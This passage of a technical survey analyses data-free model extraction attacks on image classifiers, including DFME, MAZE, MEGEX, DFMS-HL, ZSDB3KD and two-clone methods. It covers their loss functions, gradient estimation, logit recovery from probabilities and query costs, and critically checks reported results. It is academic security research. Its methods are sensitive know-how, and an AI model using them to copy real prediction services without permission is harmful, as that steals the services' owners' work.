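The $\ell_1$ distance between two lists of numbers is the sum of their absolute differences. If $v_i$ is the victim's logit for class $i$ and $c_i$ is the clone's, DFME's loss for an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - c_i| .$$

Truong and colleagues chose this loss because earlier work on data-free distillation had found that the gradient of the KL divergence fades as the student comes to resemble the teacher. The generator needs a usable gradient to find images on which the clone and the victim disagree, and these images become rarer and harder to find as the clone improves.

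An example with two classes shows the effect. Suppose the victim gives one class a probability of 0.9, and the gap between the clone's two logits is wrong by a small amount $h$. The KL divergence is then about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times h^2$. Its slope with respect to $h$ is $0.09h$, which falls from 0.009 at $h = 0.1$ to 0.0009 at $h = 0.01$. The $\ell_1$ loss on logits that sum to zero is $|h|$, and its slope has size 1 however small the error gets. The contrast is greater when the victim is more confident, because at a probability of 0.99 the KL slope is only about $0.01h$.

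For any number of classes, write $V_i$ and $C_i$ for the two models' probabilities and $\delta_i = V_i/C_i - 1$ for the relative gap between them. When the gaps are small, the gradients with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \sum_i \delta_i\left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial C_i}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v_i-c_i)\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x}\right).$$

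The KL gradient weights each class by a factor $\delta_i$ that goes to zero as the clone improves, while the weights in the $\ell_1$ gradient are 1 or −1. The KL gradient also contains derivatives of probabilities instead of logits. Truong and colleagues prove that the matrix that converts logit derivatives into probability derivatives has all its eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the conversion can only make the gradient smaller.

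The argument is not a proof, as they acknowledge. Terms in the $\ell_1$ sum can cancel, and the differences in its brackets can shrink as the clone learns to respond to pixels the way the victim does. The $\ell_1$ gradient can therefore fade too, though without the extra factor $\delta_i$. Their measurements during the attack on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. As the clone improved, the KL gradient became much smaller, while the $\ell_1$ gradient declined more slowly and by less. The clone trained with KL divergence also learned more slowly and levelled off earlier.

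Whether the fading gradient *causes* the eleven-point difference in accuracy is less certain. DFME trains its generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient shrinks evenly, Adam largely cancels the shrinkage, so the generator's weights should keep changing at much the same speed. But changing the loss in DFME also affects the clone, which trains with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and so lacks this correction. With KL divergence, the gradient for the clone's logit for class $i$ is $C_i - V_i$, which is close to zero for every class that both models consider unlikely. With the $\ell_1$ loss, the clone has to match the victim's logits for those classes too, so it may learn more from each image. Running the attack with one loss for the generator and the other for the clone would separate the two effects,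 but Truong and colleagues report only runs in which both networks share a loss.

### Getting logits back from probabilities

Most prediction services return probabilities, so the attacker has to work backwards to the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log V_i(x) = v_i(x) - \log \sum_{j} e^{v_j(x)} .$$

The last term is the same for every class but different for every image, and the attacker cannot compute it from the probabilities. DFME removes it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities over the $K$ classes:

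$$v_i^* \;=\; \log V_i - \operatorname{mean}(\log V_1, \dots, \log V_K) \;=\; v_i - \operatorname{mean}(v_1, \dots, v_K) .$$

A victim with three classes might output probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, with a mean of −1.423. Subtracting the mean gives logits of about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, and applying the softmax to these returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

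The result equals the true logits only if the true logits average zero over the classes. Truong and colleagues checked this on three trained networks (a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-16) and found averages within 0.00002 of zero. The recovered logits were therefore almost exact, while uncorrected log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, an error as large as the logits themselves.

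They do not explain why the average is so close to zero, but the usual way of training classifiers is a likely reason. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for the others. These gradients sum to zero, so the loss never pushes the average logit up or down. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, then gradually removes whatever average the random starting weights produced.

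The attack probably doesn't depend on the true logits averaging zero. The recovered logits reproduce the victim's probabilities exactly either way, and a clone that matches them classifies every image as the victim does. In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) centre both the victim's and the clone's logits before comparing them, so the true average no longer matters.

Uncorrected log-probabilities also reproduce the victim's answers, but on CIFAR-10 they gave the worst of DFME's three results, 73.2% accuracy. The cause is probably the term that varies between images, which the clone has to learn even though it doesn't affect which class is predicted. The generator can also increase the loss by finding images where the clone gets this term wrong, and the clone learns little about the boundaries between classes from such images. On SVHN, omitting the correction lowered accuracy by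 less than one point. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ loss did better than KL divergence only with the correction.

Logarithms also make the attack more sensitive to rounding. If a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, 0.0004 becomes 0, which has no logarithm. The attacker could substitute a small number, but the choice would be arbitrary and would shift the mean logarithm, which would change the recovered logits of all the other classes. A confident classifier gives most classes tiny probabilities, so this would happen on many images.

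### One direction per image

With one generator step and five clone steps per round, and $m$ directions per image, a fraction $5/(5 + m + 1)$ of the queries train the clone. Truong and colleagues tried five values of $m$ on CIFAR-10 and recorded how many queries had been used when the clone first reached 85% accuracy. The last column shows the number of rounds, which is that count divided by the number of queries per round.

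| Directions $m$ | Share of queries that train the clone | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | 4,300 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | 3,900 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | 4,900 |

The number of rounds the clone needed shows no clear trend as the number of directions increases. With ten directions instead of one, the gradient estimate's typical cosine with the true gradient is about three times as large, but the clone needed only about an eighth fewer rounds, and each round used more than twice as many queries. On these figures, the better estimate doesn't save enough rounds to make up for the extra queries.

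These figures are rough, though. DFME cuts its learning rates at 10%, 30% and 50% of the run, with the last cut at 10 million queries. The runs with one and three directions both passed 85% accuracy within 40,000 queries of that cut. Accuracy often rises suddenly when the learning rate is cut, so the near-tie probably reflects the schedule more than the quality of the gradient estimates. Five directions also needed more queries than eight, which suggests a good deal of chance variation. Truong and colleagues add that the curves of accuracy against queries look similar for all five settings. The experiment is decent evidence that one direction is no worse than ten in this attack, but weak evidence for any finer ranking of the settings.

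It is still surprising that one direction should be enough, since the estimate is then typically 89 degrees away from the true gradient. But it is hardly ever *more* than 90 degrees away. With one direction $u$, the estimate is $\hat g = d\,(u^{\top}g)\,u$, and its product with the true gradient $g$ cannot be negative:

$$g^{\top}\hat g = d\,(u^{\top}g)^2 \ge 0 .$$

If $u$ points downhill, the measured slope is negative, so the estimate points the opposite way, uphill. Every update therefore moves the image slightly towards more disagreement, provided the step is short enough for the slope to be accurate.

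Truong and colleagues tested whether this matters by reversing the estimated gradient at random half the time. The updates were as large and varied as before but no longer pointed uphill on average, and the clone never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the very slight bias in the right direction left intact, it reached 88%. Kariyappa and colleagues had left open whether any changing generator would supply useful queries, and this test is close to the control their experiments lacked. At least in DFME, a generator that changes at random is nearly useless.

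As in MAZE, the random errors partly cancel over a batch and over many updates, while the bias builds up. At best, when all 256 images require the same change, the batch works like one estimate from 256 directions, which typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.3 with the true gradient. Real batches will be less accurate. A very precise gradient would soon be out of date anyway, because the clone takes five steps before the generator's next update.

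By contrast, the current version of the MAZE paper reports a less accurate clone on CIFAR-10 with one direction than with ten at 20 million queries, and little difference at 30 million. Truong and colleagues describe this result more strongly, saying that Kariyappa and colleagues could not learn at all with one direction. The remaining difference between MAZE and DFME may come from the optimiser, since MAZE trains its generator with SGD. It could equally come from the loss or the networks, because nobody has varied these one at a time.

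### What an exact gradient would add

Miura and colleagues' attack, MEGEX, targets a victim that returns the gradient DFME lacks. Some services explain their predictions by marking the pixels that influenced them most. The most basic method, Vanilla Gradient, does this by returning the derivative of each class probability with respect to each pixel value, which gives 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. MEGEX puts these derivatives into the chain rule and computes the generator's gradient exactly. It needs no nudged images, so each round uses six sevenths as many queries as in DFME.

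MEGEX builds on DFME's published code. Both attacks were run five times per setting, and the table gives the average accuracy of the clones. The CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy was 95.5%.

| Queries | MEGEX, $\ell_1$ loss | DFME, $\ell_1$ loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

With exact gradients, the clone was nearly as accurate after 1 million queries as it was with estimated gradients after 10 million. A weak estimate is therefore enough to train the generator, but it makes the attack much slower. Kariyappa and colleagues had found a smaller gap between exact and estimated gradients in MAZE, 3.8% on average, but they estimated each gradient from ten directions and included easier tasks in the average. On SVHN, both attacks in Miura and colleagues' experiment reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the victim.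 Both had reached about 92% after half a million queries.

With KL divergence as the loss, the attacks using exact and estimated gradients both ended at 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so noise in the estimates cannot be what limits accuracy. Miura and colleagues conclude that the gradients point in the right direction but are too small to train the generator efficiently. They also use Adam for the generator, so the same doubt about that explanation applies here. The result is equally consistent with the clone learning too little from KL divergence.

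MEGEX threatens fewer models than DFME because it needs a victim that returns raw gradients for all ten classes. An explanation of only the top class would omit nine tenths of those numbers, and Miura and colleagues leave open whether the attack would work with more refined explanation methods such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The experiment is probably more useful as a measure of what DFME loses by having to estimate gradients.

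It also makes an untested suggestion by Truong and colleagues look attractive, which is that an attacker first train a rough clone on whatever surrogate images are available and only then switch to generated queries. DFME is slowest at the beginning, when a million queries produced a clone with 33.6% accuracy. In their surrogate experiments, 50,000 pictures of house numbers were enough to train a clone of a similar victim to 66.6%. House numbers are unrelated to animals and vehicles, and anyone can download the pictures, so even an attacker with no relevant images could start this way. It is unknown whether the generator could then keep improving the clone smoothly.

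### Reruns and the cost of tuning

Miura and colleagues obtained 80.6% for DFME, 7.5 points below the original 88.1%, even though they used the original code and the same budget. In a few runs the clone failed to learn, so they stopped any run still below 40% after 10 million queries and started again. Their figure is therefore a little high for the stated budget, since a real attacker would have to count the queries from the abandoned runs.

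The original 88.1% has no error margin and may have come from a lucky run or more careful tuning, which could explain the gap. An error in the published code probably doesn't explain it, because Miura and colleagues report using the paper's generator learning rate of 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. The code's default rate didn't match the paper until Truong and colleagues changed it in January 2022, so anyone who used the earlier default ran a different attack.

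Later comparisons do not settle which figure is more typical. *DisGUIDE*, a later attack by Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, lists DFME at 88.10% without an error margin but gives one for its own result, so they probably copied the number. A rerun in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) placed DFME behind two newer attacks on all four datasets, although it used more queries.

Truong and colleagues note that none of their query budgets include the queries spent on tuning hyperparameters such as learning rates. Their preliminary experiments suggested that accuracy can be sensitive to these settings. In *Effect of parameter tuning on reducing the number of queries required*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van Veen (2022) ran a slightly modified DFME against a classifier of MNIST digits and counted the queries until the clone reached 95% accuracy. Some settings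 needed more than 125,000 queries, and the best needed about 15,000. Even with identical settings, one run could take three times as long as another.

Tuning can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but it only helps if the tuning itself uses no queries to the victim. Van Veen's systematic search on MNIST covered 48 combinations of settings. Trying them all at 15,000 queries each, the number the best one needed, would take 720,000 queries, far more than tuning could eliminate. The attacker would also have no labelled test images to show which combination worked best. An attacker can avoid both problems by tuning the attack on their own classifier, though the settings may not carry over to the real victim. Truong and colleagues used the same settings for both their victims, apart from the query budget, which is mildly encouraging. Miura and colleagues, however, changed the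 generator's learning rate tenfold between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### The disagreement over MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% accuracy for MAZE on CIFAR-10, but Truong and colleagues reached at most 45.6% when they reimplemented it. They worked from the paper's description because Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code, and they call the result a best-effort reproduction.

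The two numbers come from different experiments. The original attacked a ResNet-20 with 30 million queries, while the rerun attacked a ResNet-34 with 20 million. MAZE's own results at 20 million queries were below 0.90 in normalised accuracy, or about 83%, so the gap is smaller when the number of queries is equal. It is still almost forty points, and changing the victim network would not normally lower accuracy that much for an attack that is supposed to work without knowing the victim's architecture.

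The rerun's settings may explain MAZE's low score, however. DFME with KL divergence uses the same loss as MAZE, with a cruder gradient estimate and no experience replay, yet it reached 76.7% in Truong and colleagues' tests and 72.1% in Miura and colleagues'. An attack built on KL divergence can therefore do much better than 45.6% on this victim. MAZE's generator trains with SGD at a fixed starting learning rate of 0.0001, and without Adam to rescale the updates, the generator's learning speed depends directly on the size of the gradient. A rate that suited a ResNet-20 victim could easily be wrong for another one. On SVHN, where the generator matters less, the rerun of MAZE reached 91.1% and beat DFME with KL divergence by more than six points.

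The failed rerun is therefore better evidence that MAZE is fragile than that its published result is wrong. Fragility is a weakness in an attack, because an attacker who cannot see the victim's training data has little to tune against. Truong and colleagues also write that DFME's accuracy exceeds the published accuracy of MAZE. This is true at 20 million queries, where normalised accuracy was 0.92 for DFME and below 0.90 for MAZE, but not at 30 million, where DFME reached 0.94 and the current version of the MAZE paper reports 0.97.

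That version, revised in October 2022, links to public code, so other researchers can now check the 89.85% figure. Miura and colleagues made their comparison before the code was available and included only DFME.

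## DFMS-HL: stealing when the service returns only a label

MAZE and DFME both need a victim that returns probabilities. If a service returns only the label of the most likely class, their method of estimating the generator's gradient stops working. Rosenthal and colleagues call returning only labels a simple defence, since the service's predictions stay as accurate as before. DFMS-HL (data-free model stealing, hard label) gets around this defence by training the generator without querying the victim.

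It is unclear how many services return only a label. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022), which presents DFMS-HL, states that most services return only the top label. Truong and colleagues had written that most return probabilities. Sanyal and colleagues give no count to support their claim.

### Why forward differences fail

Suppose a victim tells cats from dogs, and an attacker moves an image along a straight line that crosses the decision boundary. Let $t$ be the position on the line, with the boundary at $t = 0$, and let the victim's probability for "dog" be $1/(1+e^{-t})$. With soft labels, the attacker sees this probability. With hard labels, the attacker sees only 1 for "dog" when $t$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. A step of 0.001, the length MAZE uses, gives these forward differences:

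| Position $t$ | Forward difference, soft labels | Forward difference, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0 |
| −0.0004 | 0.250 | 1,000 |

The hard-label difference is zero unless the step crosses the boundary, and then it is 4,000 times too large. If the starting positions are spread evenly between −5 and 5, one step in 10,000 crosses the boundary, so the average difference is 0.1, close to the soft-label average of 0.099. But an attacker would need tens of thousands of queries to see even a few crossings. Crossings are even rarer for real images, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary. A step of 0.001 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.00002 toward or away from the boundary.

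DFME's logit reconstruction fails too, because a hard label amounts to a probability of 0, which has no logarithm, for every class but one.

In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) ran DFME on hard labels with different losses. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell from 88.1% with soft labels to 56.35% with the standard cross-entropy loss and 68.40% with a multi-margin loss, which penalises the clone unless its score for the class the victim predicts exceeds every other score by a set margin. On SVHN, where even noise queries can train a fairly accurate clone, accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 93.9%.

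The attack probably remains partly effective because the disagreement depends on the clone as well as the victim. When a nudge leaves the victim's label unchanged, the clone's output still changes a little, and the forward difference measures that change, so the generator learns to make images on which the clone is less confident in the victim's label. But the attacker could have computed the clone's contribution exactly without querying the victim, so the query for the nudged image is wasted.

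### ZSDB3KD: measuring the distance to the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) used this distance to make adversarial examples in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. Their attack moves an image in a chosen direction until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Ten halvings, at one query each, narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. The distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so forward differences can estimate its gradient, but each distance takes many queries to measure. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed between 41,000 and 134,000 queries per image, depending on how small the alteration had to be.

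Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, used such distances to copy a classifier. The method, ZSDB3KD, reconstructs a soft label for each image from its distances to the other classes. To measure the distance from a cat image to the class "dog", it starts from an image that the victim calls a dog and searches along the line between the two until it finds the boundary. It then looks for a nearer boundary point. It nudges the current point in 200 random directions $u_q$ and averages them with a sign that depends on the victim's answer:

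$$\hat n = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{q=1}^{200} s_q\,u_q, \qquad s_q = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the victim answers "dog"} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the boundary, about half of all nudges change the label, so every answer is informative. The average $\hat n$ points roughly straight across the boundary into the region labelled "dog". The method takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the cat image for a new boundary point, and repeats until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

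A class with a nearby boundary should get a higher probability than one with a distant boundary. For an image of class $m$ at distance $r_n$ from each other class $n$, Wang sets

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2} \;\;(n \neq m), \qquad a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{n\neq m}\frac{1}{r_n},$$

and applies the softmax to these scores at a temperature of 0.3. With three classes and distances of 1 and 2, the image's own class gets a probability of 0.59 and the others get 0.28 and 0.13. If both distances double, the image's own class rises to 0.78, as it should for an image further from any boundary.

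These reconstructed labels work well. With the real CIFAR-10 training images, a clone of a small network called AlexNet reached 78.30%, slightly better than the 77.81% from ordinary distillation with the victim's true probabilities. But the same clone reached 77.28% when it learned from the correct class names alone, so with good images, soft labels added only about one percentage point.

An attacker without data has to make the images too. Wang assumes that training images lie further from the victim's boundaries than noise does, so ZSDB3KD starts from noise and pushes each image away from its nearest boundary, step by step. Each step needs a new search for the nearest boundary point. For CIFAR-10, Wang made 8,000 images per class, with 100 steps per image and a limit of 5,000 queries on the search. If every search uses its full allowance, a single class takes

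$$8{,}000 \times 100 \times 5{,}000 = 4{,}000 \text{ million queries.}$$

Wang doesn't give a total number of queries. Sanyal and colleagues put it at 4 billion, or 50,000 for each of the 80,000 images. The settings allow up to ten times as many queries for ten classes, though searches that stop early would reduce the total.

Despite all these queries, the clone reached only 59.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.30% for the victim. Without data augmentation (cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the images), it reached only 37.58%. The generated images must be the weak point, since reconstructed labels had worked so well on real images.

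### Training the generator without the victim

DFMS-HL makes no attempt to recover soft labels. Sanyal and colleagues train the clone directly on the victim's hard labels, with the cross-entropy loss, and concentrate on getting better images. Their generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it competes with a discriminator $D$ over a set of proxy images:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{proxy}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

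Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is a proxy image. This adversarial loss keeps the generated images looking similar to the proxy images, which can be photographs of things the victim was never trained on or drawings made by a short program.

The program makes the drawings by placing triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses at random on plain backgrounds of 100 by 100 pixels, then blurring the results and shrinking them to 32 by 32. Half of the 50,000 drawings contain large overlapping shapes and half contain small ones. Sanyal and colleagues convert them to greyscale because the victim distributes grey drawings more evenly among its classes than coloured ones.

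### The class-diversity loss

A generator that only has to fool the discriminator may produce images that the victim nearly always puts in the same few classes. The clone is then trained on hardly any examples of the other classes. A missing class does more harm when the victim returns only labels, because its answers for other images give no probability for that class.

DFMS-HL therefore adds a class-diversity loss. For a batch of $N$ generated images $x_i$, let $C_j(x_i)$ be the clone's probability for class $j$. Then

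$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_j(x_i).$$

If the clone confidently classifies every image as a frog, one $\alpha_j$ is 1, the others are 0 and the loss is 0. If the batch is spread evenly over ten classes, every $\alpha_j$ is 0.1 and the loss reaches its minimum of $-\log 10$, or about −2.3. The generator minimises the sum of its adversarial loss and $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, with $\lambda = 500$ for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100.

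Ideally, the attacker would balance the classes the victim predicts, but that requires the victim's gradient. DFMS-HL uses the clone's probabilities instead and backpropagates through the clone. Sanyal and colleagues describe the clone's gradients as a proxy for the victim's that becomes more accurate as the clone improves. This substitution is easier here than in MAZE or DFME, where replacing the victim with the clone would make the disagreement zero everywhere. Beetham and colleagues note that DFMS-HL's losses don't directly reward images on which the clone and victim differ.

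The class-diversity loss also has a loophole. If the clone is completely unsure about every image and gives each class a probability of 0.1, every $\alpha_j$ is again 0.1, and the loss is as low as for a perfectly balanced batch. The loss comes from *DeGAN* (Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues, 2019), a distillation method that requires the classifier itself. *DeGAN* pairs it with a second loss that makes the classifier confident about each image, but DFMS-HL leaves that second loss out. The loophole seems to do little harm in practice, because the victim's labels for the generated images ended up evenly distributed. Some ambiguous images may even help, since the clone can learn from them where its boundaries differ from the victim's.

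### The order of training

The clone is useless as a stand-in until it has learned something, so DFMS-HL builds it up in stages:

1. Train the generator and discriminator on the proxy images, without the victim.
2. Have the victim label 50,000 images, a mix of proxy and generated ones, and train a first clone on them.
3. Train the generator further with both losses, using this clone for the class-diversity loss.
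4. Have the victim label 50,000 images from the improved generator and train a new clone from scratch.
5. Alternate one step for the generator and discriminator with one step for the clone, on newly labelled images, until the query budget is gone.

With grey drawings and an AlexNet victim, the first clone was 44.57% accurate. The last stage uses 50,000 queries per epoch, so 160 epochs take 8 million queries. The earlier stages add only 100,000. Every query gives the clone a labelled image, compared with 71% of queries in DFME and 31% in MAZE. The whole attack on CIFAR-10 took about five hours on one graphics card.

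### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Sanyal and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 that had 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 as the clone. They also built a soft-label variant, DFMS-SL, in which the clone learns from DFME's reconstructed logits. The 40 CIFAR-100 classes in the table include flowers, furniture, trees and food containers, but no animals or vehicles. Normalised accuracy is in brackets.

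| Proxy images | DFMS-HL, about 8 million queries | DFMS-SL, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% (0.96) | 93.96% (0.98) |
| 10 of those classes | 85.53% (0.89) | 90.88% (0.95) |
| SVHN house numbers | 84.83% (0.89) | not reported |
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% (0.88) | 91.24% (0.95) |

With drawn shapes and hard labels, DFMS-HL came within four points of DFME's 88.1%, although DFME had soft labels and 20 million queries. On a ResNet-18 victim, Sanyal and colleagues report 85.92% for DFMS-HL and 50.18% for ZSDB3KD, which used about 500 times as many queries.

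The SVHN result gives a rough idea of how much the generator adds. When Truong and colleagues sent house-number images directly to a similar victim, the clone reached 66.6% accuracy, even with soft labels. DFMS-HL used such images only as a starting point and reached 84.83% with hard labels. Part of the gain must come from making more queries, since Truong and colleagues had at most 50,000 distinct images.

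The soft-label variant, DFMS-SL, also offers evidence on whether DFME's $\ell_1$ loss mainly helps the generator or the clone, which DFME left open. In DFMS-SL, only the clone uses that loss. Replacing it with KL divergence lowered accuracy by about three points, from 91.24% to 88.40%, whereas the same change in DFME lowered it by more than eleven. If the clone accounts for a similar drop in both attacks, most of DFME's drop came through the generator, as Truong and colleagues had argued. This is only suggestive, because the two attacks train on different images.

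CIFAR-100 is much harder. With drawn shapes as proxy images and 10 million queries, the clone reached 43.56%, against 78.52% for the victim. With CIFAR-10 photographs instead, it reached 72.83%. Sanyal and colleagues take these results as evidence that the clone's gradients are an effective substitute for the victim's. But the clone supplied the gradients in both runs, and changing the proxy images changed accuracy by 29 points, so the proxy images seem to matter at least as much. Rosenthal and colleagues later reached 62.04% with the same number of queries and no proxy images, by training two clones.

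Beetham and colleagues reran DFMS-HL with drawn shapes against their own victims and got lower figures, 79.61% on CIFAR-10 and 35.78% on CIFAR-100. They compare the CIFAR-10 result with the 85.92% for a ResNet-18 victim, but their victim was a ResNet-34, so 84.51% is the closer comparison. The remaining gap of almost five points is about as large as the differences that papers in this field present as progress.

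### Queries, diversity and the choice of drawings

Sanyal and colleagues studied the parts of DFMS-HL mostly on an AlexNet victim with drawn shapes, where the full attack reached 67.03% accuracy. They report that it does well with 1.26 million queries and stops improving within 8 million, so an attacker who pays per query could stop much earlier and lose only a modest amount of accuracy. More queries would not have closed the gap to the victim's 80.18%, so the limit on this victim came from the images or the labels.

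The class-diversity loss raised accuracy by about 6%. Its weight, $\lambda$, had little effect. With images from ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxy data, accuracy stayed between 69.1% and 69.7% for every $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000.

Freezing the discriminator did more damage, cutting accuracy from 67.03% to 57.06%. Within a few epochs, the generated images lost their variety and structure. The generator evidently needs the proxy images throughout the attack, even after it has learned to imitate them.

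The type of drawing mattered most. On a ResNet-18 victim, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone 56.30%, and the two together 85.92%. The choice of clone also mattered. With proxy images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, a GoogleNet clone reached 84.50% and a halved AlexNet 62.64%.

### Whether drawn shapes count as data

Beetham and colleagues object that even a set of random shapes "breaks the truly data-free setting". Rosenthal and colleagues likewise contrast DFMS with their own attack, which needs no proxy images and which they call completely data-free. Sanyal and colleagues answer that they list the results with shapes as data-free because these runs use no additional data. A program draws the shapes, so the attacker does not have to collect any images.

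For drawn shapes, their answer is convincing on cost, since anyone can make 50,000 such drawings for free and without knowing anything about the victim's images. The drawings do rest on assumptions about what pictures look like, such as solid objects with edges in front of a background. But ZSDB3KD's flips and rotations and the convolutional design of every generator in these attacks also rest on assumptions about pictures. A fairer complaint is that Sanyal and colleagues could compare different drawings on labelled CIFAR-10 test images, which an attacker would not have.

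The answer does not cover the 92.06%, which depends on real photographs. Sanyal and colleagues call the 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and none of them shows an animal or a vehicle. However, *DeGAN*, by Addepalli and colleagues, shares two authors with DFMS-HL and calls CIFAR-100 a related dataset because both sets consist of natural images of the same size. "Data-free" could mean only that the attacker lacks the victim's own data, but MAZE and DFME work without any images, so the result to compare with theirs is the 84.51% for drawn shapes.

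It is unclear how much the drawings would help against other victims. Sanyal and colleagues tried them only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most pictures show an object in front of a background. Medical scans may not have this layout. When Addepalli and colleagues gave *DeGAN* random noise as its proxy images, the student reached only 23.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with full access to the classifier. DFMS-HL could fail similarly if the drawn shapes resemble a victim's images as little as noise resembles photographs.

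## Dual Students and DisGUIDE: a second clone in place of gradient estimates

DFMS-HL trains its generator without querying the victim, but none of its losses steers the generator towards images that the clone gets wrong. A single clone can't provide that signal, because finding its errors requires the victim's answers. Dual Students and DisGUIDE, both from 2023, therefore add a second clone. Both clones learn from the same images and the same answers, and the generator is trained to produce images on which they disagree. Since the attacker owns both clones, backpropagation gives the exact gradient of their disagreement without querying the victim.

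Beetham and colleagues presented Dual Students at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and Rosenthal and colleagues presented DisGUIDE (disagreement-guided data-free model extraction) at AAAI, a general AI conference. Dual Students is close to DFME with a second clone added. DisGUIDE also uses MAZE's experience replay and DFMS-HL's class-diversity loss. Both attacks can work with hard labels because they use the victim's outputs only as training targets for the clones.

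### What disagreement between clones proves

If two clones give different outputs for an image, they can't both match the victim. Dual Students turns this into a bound. Write $V(x)$, $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ for the outputs of the victim and the two clones. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert C_1(x) - C_2(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert C_1(x) - V(x)\rVert + \lVert C_2(x) - V(x)\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is the clones' total error. Ideally the generator would maximise this error, but the error's gradient depends on the victim. The left-hand side is the disagreement between the clones, which doesn't involve the victim. If the clones disagree strongly on an image, their total error on it must also be large.

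The reverse is not true. Suppose the victim gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "frog", while the clones give 0.2 and 0.3. The clones are off by 0.7 and 0.6, but they disagree by only 0.1. On a second image the victim again gives 0.9, and the clones give 0.8 and 1.0. Each clone is now off by only 0.1, but they disagree by 0.2, so the generator scores higher with this image. Beetham and colleagues write that raising the disagreement ensures that one of the clones moves further from the victim. The example contradicts this, because the second image has twice the disagreement of the first but a total error of 0.2 instead of 1.3.

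The trouble is that shared errors cancel. With $e_1 = C_1 - V$ and $e_2 = C_2 - V$, the clones' difference is $e_1 - e_2$. If the errors in one class's probability average zero, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1 - e_2)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Clones with uncorrelated errors typically disagree by $1.41\sigma$. At a correlation of 0.9 they typically disagree by $0.45\sigma$, and at 1 they never disagree, however wrong they are.

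The errors of DisGUIDE's two clones are probably somewhat correlated, because the clones have the same architecture and train on the same images and answers. They differ only in their random starting weights and in small hardware and software variations in the arithmetic. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could in theory agree completely on wrong answers. They never saw this happen and suggest retraining if it does, but an attacker without test images would have trouble noticing the problem.

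Shared errors are less harmful than the bound alone implies, because the victim labels every image used to train the clones. If both clones mistake a generated cat for a dog, training on the victim's label corrects both. A shared error can last only on kinds of images that the generator rarely makes, and the disagreement loss doesn't train the generator to make more of them.

### How the gradients compare

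To test how good a substitute the second clone is, Beetham and colleagues used access to a victim's internals to compute the true gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the image. They normalised this gradient and the one each attack would use, then measured how far each attack's gradient was from the true one. The two-clone gradient was closer than DFME's forward-difference estimate. This held for soft and hard labels, and for generated images and real CIFAR-10 test images.

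Forward differences along one direction are easy to beat on this measure. Two gradients of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$ apart, which is 1.41 when they are at right angles. DFME's estimate has a typical cosine of 0.018 with the true gradient, so its distance should be about 1.40, barely better than a direction with no information in it. (This assumes that "normalised" means scaled to length 1. The printed formula divides by the size of the loss instead, probably by mistake.)

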